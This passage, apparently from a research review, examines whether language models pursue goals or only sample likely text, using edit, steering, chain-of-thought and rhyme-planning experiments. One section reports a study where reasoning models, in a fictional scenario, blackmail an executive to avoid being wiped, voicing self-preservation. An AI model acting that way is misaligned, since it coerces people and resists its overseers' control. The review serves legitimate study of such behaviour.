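A comment on janus's essay made nearly the same point without mathematics. The commenter agreed that the model's answers had collapsed but thought it a stretch to explain this by goals. In the answers about bugs, the second statement always contrasted with the first but never affected the last, so the answers returned to the same ending without any steps leading to it. The commenter would have found the goal explanation much more convincing if the model had written intermediate steps that justified the same conclusion. The commenter thought the wedding stories might have qualified if anyone could have reproduced them.

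The objection is a good one. The return looked like steering because the new sentences fitted the edit, but any competent next-token model writes sentences that fit the preceding text, and those sentences may not help bring about what follows. An experimenter could test whether they did by deleting them and measuring the probability of the ending again. If the probability barely changed, the sentences contributed little to the ending.

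A harder test would be to insert a sentence that supports a definite answer, such as "Scientists have described about a million species of insect." A model following a template would ignore the sentence and end as usual, whereas a model pursuing an evasive conclusion would have to address the evidence, perhaps by writing that the question depends on what "real" means. If the model responded to different insertions with different arguments, each suited to the inserted sentence, but always reached the same conclusion, a template would be a poor explanation.

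New arguments for an old conclusion would rule out a fixed template, but the model could still be only sampling. People usually give reasons that support their conclusions, so a model trained on their writing should do the same. If alignment has made the model nearly certain that an assistant ends evasively, ordinary prediction will favour reasons that lead to an evasive ending. Its output could then match that of a reward-seeker exactly, as the mathematics of the KL penalty showed. A written reason may also play no part in how the model reaches its answer.

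### What a discriminating experiment needs

An experiment with edited text would distinguish a model that finds new routes to an ending from one that merely has a strong habit if it included the following:

- A nudge that should stick if the model has no goal. Before running the test, the experimenter writes down how a template and a sharpened base model would continue, and chooses an edit after which both would end differently from the original answer.
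- A base-model control. The base model continues the same edited text many times at a temperature above 0, which shows how far the edit moves the ending without alignment.
- Intermediate steps that change to suit the edit and make the ending more likely. Deleting them, or swapping in the steps from another answer, should lower its probability.
- A change of goal. The experimenter asks for a definite answer and then inserts an evasive sentence. A model that pursues what the user asked for should work its way back to a definite answer, while a model with one fixed habit should drift to its usual ending.

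## Experiments that change the text and watch what returns

In 2025 and 2026 several teams ran tests like janus's on many models and thousands of texts. In their results, "the same answer came back" can mean that a model returned to its earlier wording, its usual style, the topic the user asked about, or the same conclusion by a new route. Repeated wording suggests a narrow distribution, whereas we would expect a model with a goal to reach the same conclusion by new steps. None of these experiments included a base model, so they cannot show what alignment added.

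### What to compare an edited run with

Greedy decoding removes random variation, so any difference after an edit must come from the edit. But a single greedy run can hide a large shift in probability or exaggerate a small one. If the edit reverses a near tie between two candidates for an early token, the rest of the answer can be completely different.

At higher temperatures, answers differ even when nobody edits the text. Suppose a model gives answer A 70 per cent of the time and B otherwise. Two unedited runs will disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If an experimenter starts only from runs that ended in A, 30 per cent of unedited reruns will end in B. Reusing the same random numbers does not solve the problem, because the edit changes the distributions they are used to sample from.

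A fair test compares many continuations of the edited text with many of the unedited text, all from the same point. The standard error of a rate near 70 per cent is about 5 percentage points with 100 continuations and about 16 with eight.

### Paraphrases that come back

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight instruction-tuned models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. In each round the model saw only the latest version. The wording fell into a two-step cycle, with each version close to the one from two rounds before. In one sentence about the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard", then a "protection", then a "safeguard" again.

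The team measured the cycle with the score

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where Tᵢ is the text after round i and d is the edit distance, the share of the text that someone would have to change to turn one version into the other. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.60. For comparison, an ordinary paraphrase was at a distance of 0.68 from its source, which would correspond to a score of only 0.32.

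A cycle is inevitable under greedy decoding, because the same text always leads to the same paraphrase and the number of possible paraphrases is finite. But it could take a long time to appear. If each of a million paraphrases led to another picked at random, the first repeat would come after about 1,250 rounds on average. Wang and colleagues' procedure was close to greedy, since they drew ten candidates per round at temperature 0.6 and kept the most likely one. A cycle within 15 rounds therefore shows that the models favoured only a few versions. The task also makes a cycle of two more likely, because any text is a good paraphrase of its own paraphrase.

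To disturb the cycle, the team changed 5 per cent of the text after every round. If these edits stayed in the text, two rounds would lower the score by very roughly 0.1. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it by only 0.04, from 0.77 to 0.73, so the models seem to have undone much of that disturbance. Random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more but did not end the cycle before the text turned into nonsense.

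The cycle also persisted when Wang and colleagues alternated between four models, so a model could return to wording that a different model had written and that it had never seen. Only the text passed from one round to the next, so no choice made in an earlier round could have guided this return. The narrowed-sampler account predicts this result, while a goal of giving the user fresh wording would lead away from the cycle. The cycle weakened when the experimenters chose a candidate at random instead of the most likely one, so their selection rule caused some of the narrowing.

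### Wrong steps in a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final answer, which gives an experimenter more places to intervene. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata edited the reasoning of nine such models on 600 mathematics problems and on smaller sets in science and logic. They used only problems that every model had solved. At one of five points in the reasoning, they inserted a disturbance, such as a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of reasoning about another topic. They then had the model continue from that point eight separate times.

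In most cases the models recovered almost perfectly, though the smallest did worst and early edits did more damage than late ones. A model passed a problem if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer. This criterion is lenient, because a model would still pass 99.5 per cent of problems if an edit cut its chance of being right from 99 to 90 per cent. But the two strongest models also stayed above 99 per cent accuracy when the team inserted up to five wrong steps and let them reason between insertions.

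The models usually signalled that something was wrong. About 15 per cent of sentences in unedited reasoning expressed doubt. This share rose straight after an edit and fell back within about five sentences. When a passage about slavery appeared midway through a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and went back to the problem. The appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for the opposite pattern, where a model makes its own error and later corrects it without comment. It found no convincing cases, except on problems the models had probably seen in training. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, which inserts an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 and checks the rest of the reasoning and the final answer separately.

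These recoveries meet one criterion for a discriminating experiment, because the new steps suited the particular edit. Von Recum and colleagues also added "Wait" after the edit to test whether a written doubt makes recovery more likely. On logic problems, this raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points when the edit was an unrelated opening early in the reasoning, but by only about 1 point when it was a wrong step or a false fact.

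Another of the team's tests counts against the idea that the models were returning to an answer they had already chosen. The team had one model continue another's edited reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter QwQ succeeded on 97 per cent of problems when it continued the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and on 99 per cent when it continued its own. The smaller model succeeded on 67 per cent when it continued QwQ's reasoning and on 65 per cent when it continued its own. Recovery therefore depended mainly on the ability of the model that continued the reasoning, and that model did not need to have chosen an answer beforehand.

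The chess program behaves this way when it calculates afresh from each position. The question was still in the prompt, so a capable model could work out the answer again. A good next-token sampler would do the same, because competent writers tend to correct mistakes. The two accounts would be easier to separate on problems that a model reliably gets wrong. If the model returned to its usual wrong answer, that would show it was aiming for that particular answer, since returning to it would not help solve the problem.

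Unlike the model's conclusions, its cautious style did not return after being edited out. When the team had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, the paraphrase removed most of the doubt, leaving it in about 7 per cent of sentences. The original model then continued in the more assertive style, expressing doubt in only about 8 per cent of sentences. Although the paraphrase kept the meaning, it reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit.

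### When the model follows the wrong thought

A similar experiment had nearly the opposite result. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues inserted unhelpful passages into the thinking of models of 7 to 70 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some passages were empty rambling. Others solved an unrelated question, solved a slightly altered version of the original question, or reached a wrong answer to the original question.

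When asked whether this material was helpful, most of the models correctly rejected everything except the wrong solutions, which they found much harder to spot. But when the same material appeared as the model's own thinking, every type reduced performance. Models given reasoning about an unrelated question tended to continue with that question. Larger models did worse than smaller ones after a short irrelevant opening, as they also did in two other model families. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped with wrong solutions, but the models still did much worse than when they started from scratch.

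These results probably differ from von Recum and colleagues' because of how much good reasoning was left in the text. Von Recum and colleagues usually changed one step in a model's own correct reasoning, on problems the model could solve. Yang, Lee and colleagues supplied the thinking from the beginning and did not restrict the test to solved problems. If each sentence is evidence about what kind of text this is, a model should stop returning once enough of the text points elsewhere. This may also explain why larger models did worse after a short opening, since a better predictor of text should be better at continuing an unfinished thought. A model that firmly pursued the user's question would have dropped the irrelevant one, especially since the model could identify it as irrelevant.

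Models are also much worse at repairing their own mistakes than those an experimenter inserts. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on a set of visual puzzles, reasoning models reached the right answer 23 per cent of the time after at least one detected failure in their reasoning, two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models. On a set of mathematics problems with images, both kinds of model recovered at similar rates, and on a logic test the instruction-tuned models recovered more often. The low figures make sense if recovery means working out the answer again. A model's own error often means that the problem is too hard for it, whereas an experimenter can insert an error into a problem the model can solve.

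### Ideas that return after deletion

Deleting a sentence and checking whether its content reappears tests persistence without adding outside text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with four reasoning models, using a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads company email and learns that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the assistant that afternoon. For each model, they took 20 chains of thought that had led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations from each sentence.

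The researchers measured how hard an idea was to remove by deleting a sentence that expressed it, letting the model continue, and looking for a new sentence with a similar meaning. If they found one, they cut the text there and sampled again. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survived. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", lasted about one to four rounds and were the easiest kind to remove in all four models. Plans for what to do were harder to remove.

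The team then compared the model's final actions with and without each idea, using only continuations in which the idea never came back. Self-preservation statements sound the most like an agent's goal, but they contributed little to the outcome. Removing them changed the distribution of actions by a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. For an action that starts with a 50% chance, 0.003 is a shift of about 4 percentage points. Removing plans had a larger effect.

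The persistence of plans is closer to what the agent account predicts, but it has a simpler explanation. The emails about the affair and the approaching deadline stayed in the prompt, and they make the same plan likely each time the model continues. Selection also partly explains the larger effect of plans, because a continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive was probably already heading towards some other action.

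Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as a doubt or an ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains of thought changed the rate of blackmail very little. To get more natural insertions, the team sampled many next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

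This matters for janus's editing test, because text-davinci-002 would hardly ever have written the sentence about shadows and substance. A model may ignore such a sentence even if it hasn't already chosen a conclusion, and a more plausible sentence might have changed the ending. Macar and colleagues' result fits the view that a model treats an odd line as weak evidence about what comes next. The result is hard to reconcile with a fixed decision to blackmail, which should also have held after a natural-sounding doubt. The pattern may not hold everywhere. On mathematics problems, handwritten sentences affected the reasoning immediately after them more often than the model's own sentences did.

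The same team showed that text can push a model towards an answer even when no single sentence looks out of place. They gave a model exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose chains of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt that had no hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the wrong answer instead of returning to the one it would otherwise have given. The increase was usually gradual.

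### Pushing a model off topic

Editing the text disturbs a model once, while steering can keep disturbing it at every token. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five instruction-tuned models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability. As each model wrote, they strengthened an internal feature for an unrelated concept. In one example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 began to discuss standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. Its second attempt was much better but still included a stray reference to optics.

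The researchers counted a recovery when a model openly started again and its last attempt scored higher than its first. Llama 3.3 did this in 3.8 per cent of 4,877 steered answers, and the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1 per cent. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. By this measure the models usually did not recover, although the count excludes any recovery that a model did not announce.

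To find out what triggers a restart, the team gave off-topic openings from steered answers to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and those restarts nearly always succeeded. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2 to 3 per cent of cases and succeeded about half the time. So reading off-topic text is enough to cause a restart, and the model does not need to detect internal interference. The sampler account predicts this, because off-topic text makes a correction more likely to come next.

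Why the model stays on topic after the correction is harder to explain, since the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues compared 447 corrected passages with two other kinds of steered text, scoring each passage for relevance out of 100.

| Text written under steering | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Answer from the beginning | 8.7 |
| Continuation after an ordinary on-topic passage of similar length | 30.4 |
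| Text after the model's own correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, some internal process that resists the steering, or both. It could also come from how the team chose the examples. They count an episode as resistance only if the later attempt improved on the first. If they applied that definition here, the bottom row contains only attempts that improved on the first, while the other two rows contain unfiltered new samples.

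Some evidence suggests that the model's internal features contribute to recovery. When the team switched off 26 features associated with self-correction, restarts fell from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent of answers, while switching off random features did not reduce recoveries. These features affect whether the model starts again, but nothing shows that they represent the answer it returns to.

This experiment meets two of the criteria better than janus's edits did. The disturbance should persist if nothing opposes it, and the topic the model returns to changes with the user's question, so a single template cannot explain the return. It is some of the better behavioural evidence for pursuit of a goal, though the model returns to a topic, not to a particular conclusion. It is weak evidence about models in general, because most answers never recovered and the effect was substantial in only one of the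 five models.

### Advice against the first answer

Chatbots can seem certain of an answer and then abandon it when a user objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, replacing the user with an imaginary second model that gave advice. They mainly tested Google's Gemma 3 12B at temperature 1. Gemma first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received a message with the adviser's accuracy and answer, which agreed with Gemma's, contradicted it or was blanked out. Gemma's first answer stayed visible to it in half of the conditions, and the team replaced it with "xx" in the others.

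| Adviser's answer | Changed when first answer was hidden | Changed when first answer was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Blanked out | about 12% | 0% |
| Same | close to 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

Gemma changed 12 per cent of its answers when it had no new information, a figure that follows from the others in its column. These changes came from random sampling and small differences in the prompt, so experiments that draw fresh answers need a baseline. Opposing advice changed far more answers than this, so its effect is real.

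One can calculate how much the advice should matter. If the adviser is right with probability a and disagrees with the first answer, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × (1 − a) / a

If Gemma is 80 per cent confident and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63 per cent, and it should keep its answer. In the experiment, with the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have. That would take it from 80 to about 37 per cent, and it would switch answers. Agreeing advice moved its confidence by almost exactly the right amount.

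The clearest failure came with an adviser whose accuracy was 50 per cent. Its advice was no better than a coin flip, so an ideal reasoner would ignore it. But when its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched answers more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77 per cent.

A system pursuing its answer would have resisted contradiction more than these models did, so their answers were not settled in that sense. A system that simply aimed to be right would have given the advice only the weight it deserved, which these models did not do. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have made models too deferential.

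Seeing the first answer had the opposite effect and made Gemma more likely to keep it. In a separate test on even numbers, Gemma changed the visible first answer 74.5 per cent of the time when the team had replaced it with a wrong one, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was Gemma's own, so simple copying does not explain the effect. When the team said that the first answer came from another model, Gemma changed it about as often when it could see the answer (33 per cent) as when it could not (31 per cent).

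Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a drive for self-consistency. A text predictor could produce the same pattern, because people who have just given an answer tend to stand by it and feel less bound by someone else's. It could also produce the switching, because in written text a change of answer often follows a message that cites a rival answer and invites a change. But an explanation that covers both keeping and changing an answer is easy to fit after the fact. Kumaran and colleagues propose running the same test on models trained without RLHF, which would show whether alignment causes either tendency.

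## Whether a coming word is planned before it is written

Researchers can look for signs that a model has prepared its ending by reading and changing the numbers inside the network while it writes. This is more direct than editing the model's text, which cannot show preparation because a capable model could work out the same ending again from the prompt. Much of the research on these internal numbers uses rhyme, because a researcher can predict from the first line of a couplet what sound the second should end with and roughly where, but the model still chooses the word.

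In the discussion of janus's tests, the writer Gwern thought that ChatGPT rhymed too well to be ending one line on any plausible word and looking for a rhyme only at the last token of the next. Gwern suspected that tuned models plan their rhymes more than base models do, while Christiano thought that tuning might only give the same planning more weight. ChatGPT's fluency could not settle this, since Gwern also found that it kept to familiar rhymes and explained new puns incorrectly. Gwern suggested rhyme as a test case for researchers who study the inside of networks, and several teams have since used it.

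### Forward and backward planning

In forward planning, the model's internal state at one token represents a later word and helps cause the model to write it. In backward planning, that state also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model plans only if it does both. Their example is a model completing "The capital of Texas". The model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and if removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin", this is forward planning. But it isn't backward planning, because the word in between, "is", would be the same whatever the capital was.

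Forward planning is a small-scale case of an encoded answer. Backward planning comes closer to pursuit, because the model chooses the words leading up to the planned word to suit it. It still falls short of pursuit if the model drops the planned word as soon as something disturbs the words leading up to it.

To test for either kind, researchers intervene at a particular place in the network. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, the model's internal state at that token. Components called attention heads carry information from the states at earlier tokens to the state at the current one. The model could therefore store a plan for a rhyme in its state at the end of the first line, and attention heads could carry it to later tokens.

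### "Rabbit" and "habit"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small public model from Anthropic, plans a coming word before writing it. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They studied the process with a transcoder, a second network that re-expresses part of the model's computation as many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and a researcher can often match one to a recognisable concept.

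At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, some active features represented the word "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed them, the model much more often ended on another rhyme, such as "habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, with the comparison to a starving animal replaced by "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers could also make the model write "green", which does not rhyme with "grab it", by injecting a feature for that word.

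The injection is good evidence of forward planning, because nothing in the first line called for "green". The new wording before "habit" points to backward planning. However, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders cannot examine in the same way. Training a transcoder of this kind also takes days on a powerful processor, even for a model of modest size.

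### Steering a single token

Maar and colleagues used a cheaper method on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They had Claude write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light". To steer a model from the "-ing" family to the "-ight" family, they calculated

v = 1.5 × (average state for "-ight" lines − average state for "-ing" lines)

and added v to the model's state at one token near the end of the first line. They did not intervene again while the model wrote the second line.

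Given a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Google's Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards a rhyme in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. The exceptions were two small base models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

The steering usually selected a sound rather than a particular word. In a separate test, the team tried to steer two of the models between "light" and "night" as the last word. This changed the probability by at most about 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families did. A model can therefore prepare a group of acceptable endings and choose among them later.

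To test for backward planning, the team removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line. Given "And stood for years, enduring every", for example, a model might supply "trick". Removing the first line removed the cue to rhyme with "brick", so any preference for that sound had to come from the remaining words. All 23 models produced words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the team repeated the test on lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme family, the models produced words from that family at nearly the same rate as they had produced the original family from unsteered lines.

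The unsteered version is weaker evidence because a second line usually continues the subject of the first. If the first line is about light, the second may well lead to "night" for its meaning alone. The steered version has less of this problem, since the rhyme changes while the first line keeps its subject. But the vector is an average over lines ending in words like "light" and "night", so it may still carry brightness and darkness along with the sound. For example, "Bathed in a golden" leads to the word "light" more than to the sound "-ight".

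Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in answers to questions. When they steered models at the end of a question from one noun to another, such as "elephant" to "whale", the article before the noun tended to change from "an" to "a". The steering changed the answer less reliably when the question strongly suggested the original noun.

Steering could in principle change only the article directly, with the noun then changing to match. A small experiment on Gemma 3 27B tested the same possibility for a verb and the number after it, using questions about quantities. If seven keys exist and four are lost, the model normally answers that there "are 3". On one such question, steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" 93 per cent of the time and "1" 58 per cent of the time. When the researchers inserted "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have affected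 the number directly as well as the verb. This question was a favourable case. Overall, steering changed the number from 3 to 1 in only 9 per cent of answers.

### Whether the middle of the line prepares its end

Hanna and Ameisen ran a stricter test on five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Unlike Claude, these models are available for anyone to download. Ameisen had also worked on the Claude study, and both studies used transcoders.

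The clearest planning the researchers found reached only one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly. Before it wrote the article, its internal state contained features for "accountant", and switching these off made "an" less likely. When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying its features for the planned noun by five made "an" more likely.

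To check whether the features for "accountant" favoured "an" simply because the two words often occur together, the researchers changed the same features while holding the model's other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of the influence had passed through intermediate features, including some that promoted the article. The model was using the coming noun to choose the word before it, which is backward planning over a very short distance.

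Couplets gave a different result. The largest of the five models rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen traced how it rhymed and found little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending became active, and attention heads then retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When the researchers replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which met the researchers' condition for forward planning.

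The test for backward planning compared second lines written with and without this steering. The last word was removed from both versions, and the steered model completed them. If the model had chosen the earlier words under steering to set up the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often after them than after the original words. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both cases.

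The intermediate words did change. The researchers measured how many tokens a steered line shared with the original before the two diverged, and compared this with ordinary sampling at temperature 1. Steered lines diverged sooner than sampled ones in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in the two smallest models. A change in the middle words is not enough to show backward planning, though, because an intervention can alter a sentence without making its ending easier to reach.

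These results probably differ from Maar and colleagues' partly because the tests differed. When Maar and colleagues removed the first line, only the middle words could suggest the rhyme, so even slight preparation could raise the rate above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept both the first line and the steering in place, and either could supply a rhyme whatever the middle words were, so weak preparation would be hard to see. Their method also missed some rhyme features, which may have left part of the original plan intact.

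Both results fit a model that prepares a few words at the end of a line. In some of the couplets that Hanna and Ameisen traced, a feature for "night" became active early enough to help produce the phrase "in the night". They also strengthened features of this kind while models continued simple children's stories. The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes wrote a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream" when steered towards "dream". But only about 10 per cent of its outputs were coherent, contained the word and adapted the text to fit it. In their closer study of Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues also found that the attention heads carrying the rhyme usually made a significant difference only towards the end of the line.

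### Information that is present but not used

A simpler way to look for a plan is to train a probe to predict the coming word from the model's internal state at an earlier token. A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, although continuing such a list takes no planning.

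Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its internal state. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that lead to different endings, copies the internal state at one token from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the second run now produces the first run's ending, the copied state contained information that the model used.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) applied both methods to couplets written by 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. In the largest model of each family, the rhyming word was much easier to predict from the state at the line break than from the state at the next token. This advantage was clear in Gemma 3 at every size, but in the smaller Qwen3 and Llama 3 models it was too small to distinguish from zero.

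As a control, they trained probes on ordinary text to predict the token eight places ahead, which is about the average distance from the line break to the rhyme in the couplets. These probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token is, so the couplet probes were detecting something specific to the rhyming task.

Ma and Rui patched between pairs of prompts, such as one ending in "fright" and another ending in "fear". They copied the state at either the last word or the line break from one prompt to the other, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the last word of the prompt the state came from. The table gives the results for several models with the states in all layers replaced at once.

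| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the information at the line break. In its early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme and patching the line break did little. Around the 30th of its 62 layers, the pattern reversed. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads that carry the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between this model and the others is very large.

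In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, a probe could read the rhyme from the state at the line break, but replacing that state changed almost nothing. One explanation is that attention routinely copies the rhyme word's information to the line break, and later layers don't need the copy because the original is still available one token earlier.

These findings agree with Maar and colleagues' steering results more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word worked in all 23 models they tested, but steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2, but when they repeated their experiment with steering instead of patching, again only Gemma 3 27B responded at the line break.

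The two teams differ over what to call a plan. Maar and colleagues count a change at the last word as evidence of planning, while Ma and Rui describe the other models as relying on the rhyme word throughout. Ma and Rui have good reason to be cautious. If someone replaced "fright" with "fear" in the prompt, any model that can rhyme would rhyme with "fear", and nobody would call that proof of a plan. Changing the model's state at that word is close to making the same replacement, especially in the early layers, where such steering usually worked best. An effect at the line break is stronger evidence, because the model must have moved the information there before writing the second line.

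A model could still choose the middle words of a line to suit the rhyme by returning to the rhyme word and working out the constraint again at each token. The test with the first line removed cannot distinguish this from a plan stored in advance, since both would leave traces of the rhyme in the middle of the line.

Patching can also fail to detect a plan. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. In some models, including Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt identified fairly well which of four common animals would appear. Yet when the researchers replaced the whole state at that token with one from a different prompt, the other prompt's animal appeared less than 10 per cent of the time. They considered planning unlikely, partly because the sentences would have suited many animals. But they left the rest of the prompt unchanged,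 and a model could have used information stored there. Maar and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in Gemma 3 27B, which could still rhyme and plan well when they blocked attention to either the rhyme word or the line break, but failed when they blocked both.

### Base models and tuned models

These studies bear on the disagreement between Gwern and Christiano. Maar and colleagues tested the base and tuned versions of every model except Qwen3 32B, which had no base version available. Tuned models generally rhymed better and scored higher on the planning measures. But the base models also had rhyme information that steering could change, and their second lines led back to the rhyme more often than chance. Steering at the line break worked in both the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Alignment therefore does not create this kind of planning.

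The higher scores do not show that tuned models plan more. All of the measures tend to rise with rhyming ability, so a model that follows its rhyme plan more consistently will also score higher. One measure counts the positions in the second line where steering changes the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of more than 1. Sharpening alone can increase this count. Suppose a base model is choosing between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and steering reverses them. The divergence is

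0.6 log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.6) = 0.08

which is far below the threshold. If a tuned model's plan is identical but its scores are ten times as large, the probabilities are 0.983 and 0.017. Reversing those gives a divergence of 3.9, and the position now counts as evidence of planning.

Another measure counts the positions where steering changes the most likely token. Tuned models tended to have higher counts as well. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would not change the count, so uniform sharpening is a poor explanation for the difference. But Christiano's account is not limited to uniform sharpening. If tuning gives the rhyme plan more weight relative to everything else, changing the plan will more often change the most likely token, even if the amount of planning stays the same.

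Hanna and Ameisen compared base and tuned Qwen3 models and found mixed results. Among models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the base versions were slightly better at choosing "an" when the coming noun required it. On sentences such as "Now there is 1", only the tuned models eventually became reliable at choosing "is". The researchers suggest that each version did better on text resembling its training, since tuning includes a lot of mathematics, while the "an" sentences describe professions and are more like ordinary documents. This is evidence against the idea that alignment increases planning in general, though it covers only plans that reach one word ahead.

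They also suggest that reinforcement learning might encourage planning, because a model that learns from its own text has to continue from a wrong "a", which teacher forcing would have corrected. This would support Gwern's view, but comparing finished models cannot test the suggestion, because their tuning mixes several kinds of training.

### Forcing the wrong word

In a small version of janus's editing test, Hanna and Ameisen gave a model a description of an accountant followed by "a" instead of "an". Models with more than 4 billion parameters named the planned noun over 80 per cent of the time after the correct article, but even the best models named it only 30 to 40 per cent of the time after the wrong one. Changing the article was often enough to stop a model from writing the noun it would otherwise have written.

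The result for quantities was more surprising. When the correct answer was several dogs and the researchers supplied "is", the smaller Qwen3 models still gave the correct number, which made the sentence ungrammatical. Qwen3 14B and 32B tended to write "1", which agrees with the verb but is wrong, even though the 14B model had planned most successfully in the earlier tests. Its plan for the number helped to choose the verb, but when the researchers supplied a different verb, that verb could override the planned number.

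This behavior makes sense for a next-token sampler, because "there is" usually comes before a single thing in ordinary writing, so the verb is evidence about the number. A model working toward the correct answer would have given it despite the bad grammar or reworded the sentence.

Gemma 3 27B did keep its answer in a similar test by Maar and colleagues, where it never wrote "1" after a forced "is". But the question about the keys was still in the prompt, so the model could have recalculated the number. To tell whether it had kept a plan or recalculated, an experimenter would have to erase the number from the model's state before forcing the verb, then check whether the model still gave the correct answer.

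The planned words in all these experiments lie within the same sentence or line of verse, whereas in janus's test the closing thought about bugs returned after a whole sentence had been inserted. Planning has tended to increase with size in the models studied so far, and larger models may plan further ahead, but a rhyme planned eight tokens in advance is weak evidence that a model plans the conclusion of a whole answer. Testing for such a plan would mean finding the conclusion in the model's state before the sentence is inserted, changing it there, and checking whether the ending changes when the inserted sentence is kept the same.

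## Whether the answer is fixed before the reasoning is written

A rhyme usually comes less than a line after the point where a model might plan it, but a final answer can come after hundreds of words of reasoning. If a model settles on its answer before it starts to reason, its internal state should already contain that answer, and changing the state should change the answer. Several teams tested this in 2026, mostly on questions with only a few possible answers.

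### Yes or no before the first step

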